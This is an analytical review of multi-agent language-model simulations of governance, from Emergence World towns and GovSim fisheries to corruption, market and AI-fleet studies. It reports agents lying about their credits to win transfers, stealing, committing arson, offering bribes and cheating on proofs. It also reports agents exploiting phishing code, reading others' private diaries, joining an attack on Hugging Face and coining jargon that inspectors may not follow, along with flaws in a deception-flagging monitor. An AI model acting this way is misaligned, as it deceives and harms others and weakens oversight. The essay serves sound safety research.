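Better evidence for peer influence comes from outside the town. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an OpenAI agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face and reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* on a DeepMind experiment in which some mathematical agents began cheating after cheats repeatedly beat their honest proofs. Others refused, and one began a boycott, writing in its research journal that it would stop proving until integrity was restored. It is therefore quite plausible that peers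 change an agent's behavior, though not for every agent, and one pair of towns is too little evidence to say how much.

### The town without crime had the most confirmed lies

Agents need no special tool to lie, so their lies don't appear in a count of crimes. Akkil and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify all 70,489 logged actions, and it flagged 81 as deceptive. They checked every flag against the towns' records, especially the ledger of credit transfers. In a typical lie, an agent announced it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, while the ledger showed it still had credits.

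Only 39 of the 81 flags were confirmed as ordinary lies. Another 14 were false alarms, and 17 concerned claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records. The remaining 11 came from two experiments that Claude agents ran, spreading false claims to measure how their neighbours responded. The check reduced the count from 28 to 12 in the mixed town and from 16 to 5 in the Gemini town.

Some of the false alarms would have been harmful in practice. One Gemini agent accurately reported that another had stolen five credits and set a building on fire, but the classifier flagged the complaint as a fabrication. A governance strategy that automatically punished agents for such flags would have punished this agent for telling the truth.

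Checking the records also made corruption look much rarer. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes, but across all five towns only two vote trades went through, and in one of those the recipient returned the payment. No bribe succeeded. A monitor that counted offers would have greatly overstated how many votes the agents sold.

The Claude town had 18 confirmed lies, more than any other town, despite its clean criminal record. However, a false claim sent to five neighbours counts five times, and the town's 29 original flags came from only about six episodes. The Claude town also kept ten agents active for the whole experiment, while the Grok town produced its four confirmed lies in about four days. The daily rates were close, at 1.2 in the Claude town and 1.0 in the Grok town. In the mixed town, only two agents ran on Claude, and they told none of the confirmed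 lies. These results don't show that Claude agents are unusually dishonest, but their clean criminal record was clearly not a reliable sign of honesty.

Akkil and colleagues also report that the towns diverged within the first week and that their outcomes were essentially fixed by then. This is trivially true of the two towns whose residents all died that week. In the Claude town, however, the classifier flagged nothing for the first nine days, so a one-week test would have missed the deception. This supports running long tests and being careful about extrapolating from the first week.

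### Weaknesses of the experiment

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the overall pattern consistent, but they report figures from only one representative run per town. One run is too few to distinguish the models' tendencies from chance. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper attributes 237 violations to the agents of the mixed town, while the web summary lists 352 crimes. The paper also gives the number of arsons by Flora as 28 in one place and 56 in another. The company has published its logs, so an outsider could probably work out which figures are correct.

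None of the four models was its developer's best, because Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions to limit the cost of running ten agents for two weeks. The Grok version did not use extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet is not Anthropic's smallest model, so the comparison between vendors is not quite equal.

The prompts may have encouraged some of the crime. They listed punching as a way to gain influence, in the same passage that called physical violence criminal. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can", and the description of the arson tool reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". Such wording could easily lead an agent to role-play. A company's purchasing agents receive no such instructions, so the town's crime rates are not a sound basis for predicting theirs.

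Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It builds agent systems for businesses, and it argues that autonomous agents need formally verified safety architectures. This interest is a good reason to want an independent replication, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### The second experiment

Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes a second experiment, which the company began on 29 June 2026. It ran newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in seven single-model towns and one mixed town. This time the researchers staged three attacks. On day four they began sending phishing messages that promised free credits. On day ten they circulated a false notice that human legislators were preparing to shut the town down. On day 13 they gave the residents a search tool, openly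 described as the product of a hack, that could read other agents' private diaries.

In the Gemini town, one agent correctly identified the phishing attack within minutes, and the residents received a warning. All ten still had some contact with the attack. One used code from the attackers' page to raise its own balance, and three days later it burned down the bank because it expected the fire to create new money. Understanding the attack did little to restrain the agents. A company that tested its agents by asking whether a message was fraudulent could get correct answers and still lose its money. This result supports program-level limits more strongly than anything in the first experiment.

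False information was also hard to remove. Every town reacted to the shutdown notice before checking it. The DeepSeek town found out in less than three hours that no such law existed, yet over the next five days its agents referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 by the agent that had published the correction. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted unverified information from others and voted to delete a resident. A 70 per cent voting threshold offers little protection against an irreversible decision if the voters all believe the same false claim.

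But the models responded to temptation differently. Nine agents in the Gemini town ran 185 searches with the diary tool, and one of them ran 140 of those. In the GPT-5.5 town, nobody read another resident's notes, and one agent offered a reward for proof that anyone had used leaked material in a decision. All eight towns also developed their own jargon. GPT-5.5 agents, for instance, used "clean null" to mean a search that had verifiably found nothing. Such jargon is harmless in itself, but an inspector who reads the logs only occasionally may no longer understand them.

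In the second experiment, the all-Grok town, now running on Grok 4.3, again ended on the fourth day, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*. Its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. This makes the first collapse look less like an accident, but the same company ran both experiments in the same basic town, and it changed both the models and the events for the second. No outside group appears to have repeated either experiment, although other researchers have started to cite the second, as in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026).

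Longer runs would be difficult because the town operates in real time, so simulating ten years of governance would take ten years. They would also be expensive. According to the Bulgarian report, the second experiment made more than 850,000 model calls and used nearly 50 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. With about 80 agents, that is roughly 600 million tokens per agent in 16 days. At the same rate, 1,000 agents would use about 14 trillion tokens a year.

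For a regulator, the main limitation is that neither experiment varied the rules. The single-model towns differed only in their models, and all the towns had the same voting threshold, energy costs and prohibitions. The results therefore cannot show whether a simple majority, a harsher penalty for theft or an outside inspector would have saved the Grok town. Researchers would have to keep the agents the same and change the rules to find out.

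## Keeping the agents and changing the rules

If the Claude town in Emergence World had also had harsher penalties than the others, nobody could have told whether its clean record came from the model or the penalties. Likewise, an experiment on rules has to put the same agents under each rule in turn, or differences between agents could be mistaken for effects of the rules. Researchers then repeat the comparison with other models, because a rule that helps one may do nothing for another.

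Most experiments of this kind also use a single model for all the agents in a group. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a mix of stronger and weaker models might produce leaders, followers and exploiters by itself, which would obscure the effect under study. Using a single model makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, since agents from different companies will often have to deal with one another.

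### A shared fishery

Many of these experiments build on GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months.

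The group can take 50 tons from a full lake every month, or 10 tons per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100. If the agents take 60, the remaining 40 double to only 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which double to 40, so the agents can't catch 60 in the third month.

Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained the lake's fish stock for the full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3 per cent of runs. These are old models, and some newer ones manage a similar lake without difficulty. The design has dated less than the scores, because a researcher can add a rule to the lake and see whether the same agents do better. Piatti and colleagues tried one such change, allowing the agents to talk, which reduced overfishing by 21 per cent.

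*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) changes who holds power. Four agents draw on a shared pool of $120, which doubles each round like the fish. In the equal version, they all choose at once and may take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the fourth version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie about it.

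Averaged over the six models in the main results, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90 per cent of runs with equal agents, 47 per cent with a boss, 23 per cent with a king and 13 per cent with a king who could lie. But the pool survived every run under a GPT-4o king who could not lie, because that king took little until the last round. GPT-5, a newer model, did equally well with a boss but failed in every run with a king.

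Leaders can help as well as harm. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues add elections to GovSim. Candidates propose fishing policies, the other agents vote, and the winner's policy guides the group, though each agent still decides its own catch. Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish in total and survived 128.6 per cent longer than leaderless groups. However, the candidates' personalities range from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups contain only neutral voters. The comparison therefore changes some of the agents as well as the rule, and altruistic candidates may account for part of the gain.

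### Laws that run as code

In these experiments the researcher chooses the institution, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, lets the agents write their own laws. Rehm's platform, GovSim-SelfGovern, keeps the five agents and the lake but requires each agent to have 7 units of fish per round, from its catch or its savings. An agent that falls short starves and leaves the game for good. The five agents together therefore need 35 units per round.

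If $S$ is the stock at the start of a round, $H$ is the agents' total catch and $C'$ is the lake's capacity in the next round, the next round starts with a stock of

$$S' = \min\{2(S - H),\ C'\}$$

The agents can take up to half of a full lake's capacity without shrinking the lake. Rehm tests three lakes that all start with a capacity of 100. One keeps that capacity, and the other two shrink within a few rounds.

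| Lake capacity | Sustainable catch | Five agents' need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The middle lake has barely enough fish to feed everyone if the agents save fish while the lake is still large. The smallest lake can feed only four agents. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. Agents that the others vote out do not count as starved, so a run can succeed with a single agent left.

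Each law is a short Python program. It can limit catches, fine agents, move savings into or out of a common treasury, or remove a member. The platform first runs the law on a copy of the current game. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing or set a catch limit so low that an agent must starve, and the author gets two chances to fix the code. The agents then vote based on a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

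Rehm argues that writing laws in code is better than writing them in ordinary language, which somebody has to translate into actions that the simulation can enforce. The translator may get a law wrong, and can use only the actions that the experimenter has provided. Code avoids the translation, but it may still not do what its author promised. One author promised a "fair lottery" to decide who would leave the lake, but the code sorted the agents by how long they had been in the game. Another law was written to pay poor agents without taking the money from the treasury. It passed the test because no agent was poor enough to be paid at the time, but the platform would have cancelled any payment that came due.

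With the large lake, the run with laws succeeded and the run without them failed in 12 of 40 matched pairs, and the reverse happened in three. The p-value is 0.035, but Rehm made six such comparisons. Six independent tests of rules that make no difference would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. After correction for the six comparisons, the p-value is 0.211. The laws probably helped, but the evidence is fairly weak.

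The average also combines very different results from individual models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws, so no law could have improved its score.

### A treasury, more thinking or a dictator

Rehm also tried three changes on the smallest lake, where ordinary lawmaking had succeeded in only one of 40 runs. The first was a treasury of 100 units. Once capacity falls to 56, the community is short by 7 units per round, so the treasury could cover the gap for about 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. But the agents receive nothing from it unless they pass a law to share it out. The second change let the models reason at length before proposing and voting. The third let one agent enact laws without a vote.

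The treasury and the extra reasoning each raised success to 27.5 per cent, or 11 runs in 40. Ten of the 11 successful communities with the treasury kept all five members, while all 11 with extra reasoning had removed at least one member, a difference that the success rate alone doesn't show.

Dictators succeeded in 15 per cent of runs. This result is a poor test of one-agent rule, because dictators passed 3.27 laws per run, compared with 10.62 for the agents that reasoned at length. It does suggest that voters were not the only obstacle, since the dictators enacted every removal law they proposed and most of their communities still failed.

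Results for individual models are even less consistent. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs with the treasury and in none with a dictator. The larger Qwen 3.5 122B succeeded in none with the treasury and in four of five with a dictator, so a researcher who had tested only one of these models would have recommended the wrong institution for the other.

### What the voters saw

Agents on the smallest lake often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to do it. Of 118 proposed removal laws where the ballot named the agents to be removed, only two passed. Removing one agent would have cut demand to 28, exactly the sustainable catch for a healthy lake, but 91 of the 118 laws would have removed at least two.

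Laws that threatened to remove someone in the future did better at the vote than laws that removed someone immediately. To find out why, Rehm took one law from a finished run and asked agents to vote on slightly different versions of it. In one version, the removal took effect immediately and the ballot named the victim. In the other, the removal would take effect only if the stock fell to 10 units, and the ballot named nobody. Voters approved the first on 8.3 per cent of ballots and the second on 54.7 per cent.

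That comparison changes both whether the victim is named and when the removal happens, and a follow-up experiment separates the two. Approval of an immediate removal was 9 per cent with a name and 15 per cent without. Approval of a later removal was 33 per cent with a name and 55 per cent without. Postponing the removal therefore had a larger effect than hiding the name. Naming the victim reduced approval of a later removal by 38.6 percentage points when the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points when it was somebody else.

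In the original comparison, two-thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the postponed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not simply missed the danger. Showing voters the full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions, but the gap between them remained.

When a company's agents approve policies for one another, the layout of the ballot is therefore part of how the company is governed. A preview based only on today's conditions can leave out a law's most serious effect. The platform could also simulate each law in a few plausible bad futures and list which agents it would remove in each.

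These votes also show how hard it is to keep the agents fixed. In a separate test on the smallest lake, agents approved their own removal on 91 per cent of ballots when given a short note about duty to the community, but on only 2.5 per cent when given a note about self-interest. Any new rule changes the text that the agents read, so part of its apparent effect may come from its wording.

### Concordia's Game Master and the corruption study

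The corruption study uses the Game Master from Google DeepMind's Concordia library because a government, unlike a fishery, cannot be simulated with a few lines of arithmetic. The component is named after the storyteller in games such as Dungeons and Dragons.

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) describes a Game Master made of smaller components, each responsible for one part of the world. Vezhnevets and colleagues borrowed this modular design from video games. A location component, for example, tracks everyone's position but gives each agent only its own. Ordinary code can handle quantities that must stay exact, such as an agent's money, an example from *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024). In principle, a researcher can therefore replace one rule without changing the rest of the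 world.

The Game Master also affects an experiment's results, since a lenient one might let a bribe succeed where a strict one would not, so researchers should publish the exact version they used. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announces a tool for building these simulations without writing code. The university also released the version of Concordia it used for its own results, including two small changes to the Game Master.

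*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, by Vedanta S P and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, uses Concordia to compare three structures of government. The centralised one, labelled "communist", concentrates authority in a small executive and a planning agency. The mixed-economy one, labelled "socialist", has an elected government, a constitutional court, and formal roles for unions and cooperatives. The federal one, labelled "us_federal", divides power between a president, Congress, courts and independent agencies. All three are rough templates and do not represent real countries.

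A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts for signs of corruption. A run counts as a governance failure if the model rated at least one segment as serious enough, with high enough confidence. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed.

| Model | Centralised | Mixed economy | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40 | 10 | 80 |
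| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, as long as a model does not already fail almost everywhere. This is true of the first two models. Averaged over both, the failure rate ranges from 20 to 78 per cent across structures, while the models' individual averages are 64 and 43 per cent. But the two smallest Qwen models also had some clean runs, and including them shrinks the gap between the best and worst structures to 31 points and widens the gap between the best and worst models to 53. Over all six models, the gaps are 21 and 57 points. The conclusion therefore depends on excluding four of the six models because of their results.

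Each percentage comes from only eight to 12 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5 mini is 47 to 99.7 per cent in the centralised structure and 7 to 65 per cent in the mixed economy, so even that large difference is uncertain. Besides their rules, the structures differ in their number of agents (21, 23 and 28 respectively), their jobs and their economies. The number of agents can't explain the whole pattern, because the smallest government failed more often than the middle one. However, the study does not show which feature of the mixed economy helped.

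The judge's errors add further uncertainty. On 200 segments that people also rated, 82 per cent of its flags were correct, and it found 74 per cent of the corrupt segments. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low. That may be true for segments but not for runs, because a single false alarm fails a run. With 150 segments per run, about the average here, a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean segments would fail 78 per cent of runs in which every segment was clean. The true rate of serious false alarms is probably much lower, since Claude failed only one run in ten in the mixed economy. Human readers could settle the matter better by checking whole runs than by checking segments.

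### Five ways to run a market

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closer to changing only the rule, since it varies the trading rule while keeping the agents, values and costs the same. Four buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of $(100-30)+(90-45)+(70-65)=120$. Efficiency is the share of those 120 points that the traders achieve, and each figure in the table is an average over ten markets of five periods.

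| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, matched by a program | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Offers one after another | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The rules also determined who benefited most. Buyers received 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices apparently made such generous offers that it gave away most of the gains.

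No model was best under every rule. Gemini achieved all of the possible gains with sealed offers but only about a third of them when offers came one after another. Claude was the weakest model at bargaining but did well with successive offers. Chupilkin therefore recommends evaluating each combination of model and rule. He claims only that the effect of rules is comparable to that of large differences between models.

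Sealed offers worked best on average, probably because a program did the matching and left the agents with less to coordinate. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) got similar results in a larger study of matching, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* They had five agents on one side, such as job seekers, find partners among five on the other, such as companies. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 100 trials in each setting, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A match is stable if no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

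When the agents negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs, at most 60 per cent of trials in any setting ended in a stable match. At least 86 per cent did in every setting under deferred acceptance, a standard procedure in which job seekers submit rankings and a program uses them to make matches. Free negotiation produced stable matches more often when job seekers chose whom to approach, and in a few settings it almost always did.

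Even when a program does the matching, the result depends on the preferences the agents report. Another procedure, top trading cycles, guarantees an efficient match if everyone reports their true preferences, and no job seeker can gain by lying. Yet in some of the labour-market settings, it produced an efficient match in fewer than half the trials.

### Does the rule matter more than the model?

The published averages allow a rough comparison across four of these studies. Write $Y(m, r)$ for the average outcome when agents running on model $m$ live under rule $r$. Each such average can be split into four parts:

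$$Y(m, r) = \mu + a_m + b_r + c_{mr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far model $m$'s scores tend to lie above or below it, $b_r$ is the same for rule $r$, and $c_{mr}$ is the remainder, which includes chance and cases where a rule suits one model better than another. If every model scored 60 under one rule and 80 under another, the rule would account for all the variation. The table gives each part's share of the squared differences from the overall average.

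| Study and outcome | Rule | Model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehm: success on the large lake, with and without laws | 9% | 71% | 20% |
| *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*: governance failures | 13% | 63% | 25% |
| Chupilkin: market efficiency | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Borah: survival of the shared pool | 46% | 33% | 20% |

Rules account for more of the variation than models in two of the studies and for much less in the other two. The results show that changing a rule can have a large effect on the same agents, so rules are worth testing, but they do not support a general claim that institutions matter more than the choice of model.

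The shares also depend on what each researcher chose to compare. Letting a king empty the pool is a drastic change, while letting agents pass laws changes little if they vote the useful ones down. Adding a few very weak models would raise the models' share in any of the studies. Rehm's and Borah's experiments have only five runs per combination, so chance affects all three columns.

The remainder is a practical problem for a regulator, especially in the market study, where it is the largest part. A rule that works well with this year's agents may work badly with their replacements, so somebody has to test it again whenever a widely used model changes. Until then, the regulator can at least compare rules by their worst result across the available models. In Chupilkin's market, the worst results are 63.8 per cent for sealed offers, 35.2 per cent for successive offers and 33.2 per cent for bargaining,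 so sealed offers would be the safest choice for a regulator who doesn't know which model the traders will use.

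## Modelling the people and organisations around AI systems

In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, a model in which simulated creatures search a grid for sugar. At each step, a creature looks around, moves to a cell with sugar and eats. It dies if its supply runs out. The creatures follow only a few such rules, yet most of the sugar tends to end up with a small minority. Social scientists have since used the same method to study markets, cities and epidemics. Some now use it to study AI governance, with firms, regulators and users in place of the creatures.

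If AI governance works mainly by changing what companies do, a simulation of it should mainly represent companies. The company that runs an AI agent pays any fines and decides which model to run, how many agents to deploy, who checks their work and whether to report an incident. It makes these decisions with competitors, customers and regulators in mind. The fishery experiments leave all of this out. Rehm's agents can pass a law against overfishing, but the simulation has no shareholders who profit from the catch and no finance ministry that can cut the inspectors' budget.

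This argument is stronger over long horizons. Most of the agents in a fleet will be gone in ten years, but companies will probably still want to save money and regulators will still have budgets. A finding about how firms respond to audits may therefore outlast several generations of models. Simple rules also take little computing power, so researchers can run a simulation many times. He's study of firms used 816 runs, most of them to check how the results changed with the parameters, while Emergence World's published figures come from one run per town.

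### Toolkits, tax models and epidemic models

NetLogo, Mesa and Repast are general toolkits for agent-based models. NetLogo has its own simple language and a library of ready-made models, including three versions of Sugarscape. Mesa is for Python programmers, and one version of Repast runs on supercomputers. These toolkits provide the clock, the map or network, and the charts, but the modeller has to add everything specific to AI, such as who the actors are and how they decide.

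Knowing which behavioural rules to give the actors is much harder than finding enough computing power, which is rarely an obstacle. By 2007, a version of Sugarscape on graphics chips could handle more than two million agents at over 50 steps a second. In He's model, replacing ambiguous rules with clear, machine-readable ones raised the share of firms operating close to the legal limit from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, because firms could find the limit more easily. A modeller can program that mechanism in a few lines with any of these toolkits, but would need evidence from real firms to know whether they search for the limit in this way.

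Tax and benefit microsimulation is much more closely connected to official data. EUROMOD, which the European Commission maintains, applies the tax and benefit rules of EU countries to survey records of real households. PolicyEngine is a similar model for countries including the United States and the United Kingdom, and anyone can change a rule on its website and see who would gain or lose.

The same method could show who would pay for a rule about AI. Suppose a government charges firms $50 a year for each AI agent but exempts firms with fewer than 100 agents. For three firms with 90, 120 and 1,000 agents, a microsimulation would calculate annual charges of $0, $6,000 and $50,000. But the firm with 120 agents could avoid the charge by moving half of them to a subsidiary, which the basic method would not take into account. The method also needs a reliable record of how many agents each firm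 runs, which governments would first have to collect.

Epidemic models have had a more direct influence on policy. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London simulated the spread of COVID-19 through the British population person by person, and their results helped persuade the government to order a lockdown. They also tested a strategy in which restrictions began when weekly intensive-care admissions passed a set level and ended when admissions fell. Modellers could correct epidemic models as events unfolded, because epidemiologists could estimate within weeks how fast the virus was spreading and hospitals counted new patients every day. Nobody keeps a comparable count of misconduct by AI agents, so a modeller could not correct an AI governance model in the same way.

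### An economic model tested on forecasts

Critics have long complained that agent-based models have enough adjustable parameters to match any data. Forecasting is a good test because the modeller cannot tune the model to the figures it is meant to predict. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) tested a model of the Austrian economy this way in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*.

The model has a simulated person for each of Austria's roughly 8.9 million residents, along with banks, a government and firms in more than 60 industries. Tax rates, wages and the links between industries come from official statistics. Households spend a fixed share of their expected income, and firms plan their output from the previous quarter's demand and the growth they expect. For each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, Poledna and colleagues set the model to the state of the economy in that quarter.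 They then ran it up to 12 quarters ahead and averaged 500 runs.

They compared the agent-based model with several standard models. One was a vector autoregression, which predicts each economic series from the latest values of all of them. One quarter ahead, the agent-based model's error in forecasting GDP was 13 per cent larger than the vector autoregression's. Twelve quarters ahead, it was 49 per cent smaller, though neither difference was statistically significant. A simpler formula, which predicts each series only from its own last value, was harder to beat. At 12 quarters, the agent-based model's GDP error was 2.7 per cent larger than this formula's, while a model of the type that central banks commonly use had an error 3.7 per cent smaller than the formula's. Again, neither difference was significant.

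The test ended roughly in a draw, which was still better than earlier agent-based models had managed. All the models benefited from revised statistics that nobody would have had at the time.

The results for individual industries are less encouraging for modelling AI. In information and communication, which includes software companies, the agent-based model's error 12 quarters ahead was 65 per cent larger than the vector autoregression's, a significant difference. A model that forecasts total output well can therefore still forecast poorly for the sector that matters here.

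Other researchers have quickly adopted the model. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends it to 38 countries and reports lower errors than the original. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) lists models at the Bank of Canada and the Bank of Italy that build on this work. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which has a co-author at the Bank of England, presents software for running such models.

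But the millions of simulated people may add very little to the accuracy of the forecasts. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, repeated the work for Austria and adapted it to Italy. They varied the number of simulated Austrians from fewer than 100 (one per 100,000 people) to nearly nine million (one per person). The forecasts were equally accurate at every size because the agents are so similar and their markets work so smoothly. Builders of an AI governance platform should run the same check before they commit to a large population.

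Di Domenico and colleagues also ran the model for 50 simulated years and found some unlikely dynamics. The model keeps population, productivity and capital constant, which is reasonable for a three-year forecast. Over ten years, however, a model with constant productivity could not represent an economy in which AI agents do a growing share of the work.

A model that forecasts very well may still be a poor guide to the effects of new rules. Policies were much the same in most of the quarters in the test, so a model could do well by extending existing trends. A regulator wants to know what would happen if a policy changed. To test whether a model can predict this, researchers would have to withhold the results of a past reform from it and compare its predictions with what happened.

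### Simulators built on language models

AgentSociety, OASIS and YuLan-OneSim simulate people with language models instead of decision rules written by the modeller, as Concordia does on a smaller scale. AgentSociety put more than 10,000 agents in a virtual city and simulated about five million interactions. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) simulates the social networks X and Reddit with up to a million agents.

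*YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the most general of the three. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. The program rewrites the description in a standard format, draws a graph of who does what in response to whom, and generates the simulation code from the graph. It can run up to 100,000 agents and comes with 50 ready-made scenarios, including court trials, compensation law and the implementation of a policy. None of the 50 is about governing AI, so a researcher would have to describe the developers, regulators and agent fleets from scratch.

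The generated code scored an average of 4.2 out of 5, where 4 means it needs minor corrections. Most of the mistakes were logical errors, such as a mismatch between an agent's instructions and its actions. In a governance study, these are more dangerous than errors that stop the program, because a simulation that fines the wrong firm will still run and produce a plausible chart. Somebody therefore has to trace individual cases by hand. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that the graph was the most important safeguard, since removing that step reduced code quality by 35.8 per cent.

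Wang and colleagues tested the simulator on a classic model of how culture spreads. They placed 100 agents on a grid, each with five cultural traits, and used language models to decide when neighbours adopted one another's traits. After 100 rounds, neighbours had become more alike, but about 35 to 40 separate cultural regions remained, which fits the theory's prediction that local agreement and global diversity can coexist. However, neighbours were still growing more alike when the run ended, so the regions might have merged later. Reproducing a well-known theory is also a fairly easy test for a language model, because its training data probably included descriptions of the theory.

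Wang and colleagues warn that early errors can build up as a simulation proceeds. They suggest having people or other language models score the agents' responses and correct the poor ones, then retraining the underlying model on the corrections. This may remove obvious nonsense. But if reviewers mark down behaviour simply because it surprises them, retraining will make the simulator produce the behaviour they expect and less likely to reveal an unexpected way around a rule.

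Language models can also write the code for a simulation in which ordinary formulas model people's behaviour. *The Policy Test Lab* (Buettner and Saremi, 2026) describes a tool that searches the research literature for existing policy models and turns them into code. Buettner and Saremi say that building a policy simulator traditionally takes two years or more, from the first interviews to the final tests. A fleet of AI agents that doubled every year would quadruple in two years, so faster methods would be useful.

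In a first trial, the tool copied an existing model of American military procurement. The original predicted that 53.0 per cent of programmes would succeed, and the copy predicted 48.9 per cent. This comparison is useful for verification, but it doesn't show whether either model matches real procurement. The tool automates an older ten-step method that ends with a modest form of validation, in which the model has to reproduce current performance under current policies. An AI governance model could at least attempt this before anyone used it to compare new policies.

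The table compares these tools.

| Tool | Scale | Time step | Data needed | Adaptive behaviour | Record of policy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetLogo, Mesa, Repast | Hundreds to millions of agents | Modeller's choice | None to run, but real data to calibrate | Whatever the modeller programs | Long, through the models that people build with them |
| EUROMOD, PolicyEngine | Survey records that stand for whole populations | Usually one year | Household surveys and tax rules | None in the basic form | Routine for taxes and benefits |
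| Poledna and colleagues' model | Up to one agent per resident | A quarter | National accounts and business statistics | Simple rules with updated expectations | Central banks have developed versions |
| Epidemic models | Up to a national population | A day or less | Census, contact and case data | Usually set by the modeller | Direct influence on pandemic restrictions |
| AgentSociety, OASIS, YuLan-OneSim | 10,000 to a million agents | Depends on the scenario | Personal profiles and a language model | Can produce unlisted moves | Mostly research so far |

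### AI agents in three imaginary hospitals

None of the tools in the table comes with a model of an AI fleet under supervision. Prakash and colleagues built one for health care. It covers three organisations: a 150-bed community hospital with four AI agents, a 400-bed regional system with ten, and an 800-bed academic centre with 22. These organisations add an average of 1, 2 and 3.5 agents a month, respectively.

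Each month, an agent may drift outside its approved role (8 per cent chance), see more patient data than it needs (6 per cent), lose its human owner (5 per cent), duplicate another agent (4 per cent), receive a malicious prompt (4 per cent), come into conflict with another agent (3 per cent) or lose its vendor's support (2 per cent). Some of these chances are higher for agents with sensitive roles. The simulation runs each organisation for six months under each of four governance conditions, with 1,000 runs of each combination.

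| Condition | What the organisation has | Assumed detection | Runs reaching the second maturity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | No central oversight | None | 0% |
| Registry only | A list of agents and their owners | 85% of duplicates, 70% of ownerless agents, little else | 0% |
| Generic risk management | A light version of a US government framework | 25–50% | 0% |
| Full framework | Registry, automatic enforcement, data limits and planned retirement | 78–92% | 18.5–21.1% |

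Under Prakash and colleagues' full framework, the regional system had 0.12 incidents per agent per month at month six, compared with 0.24 under generic risk management. Withdrawing a retired agent's credentials took 3.1 days instead of 15.5.

Several of the headline results restate the assumptions. In the runs, the full framework detected 62 to 74 per cent of events. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by the framework's average strength of 78 per cent during its six-month start-up gives nearly the same range, 61 to 72 per cent, without running the simulation.

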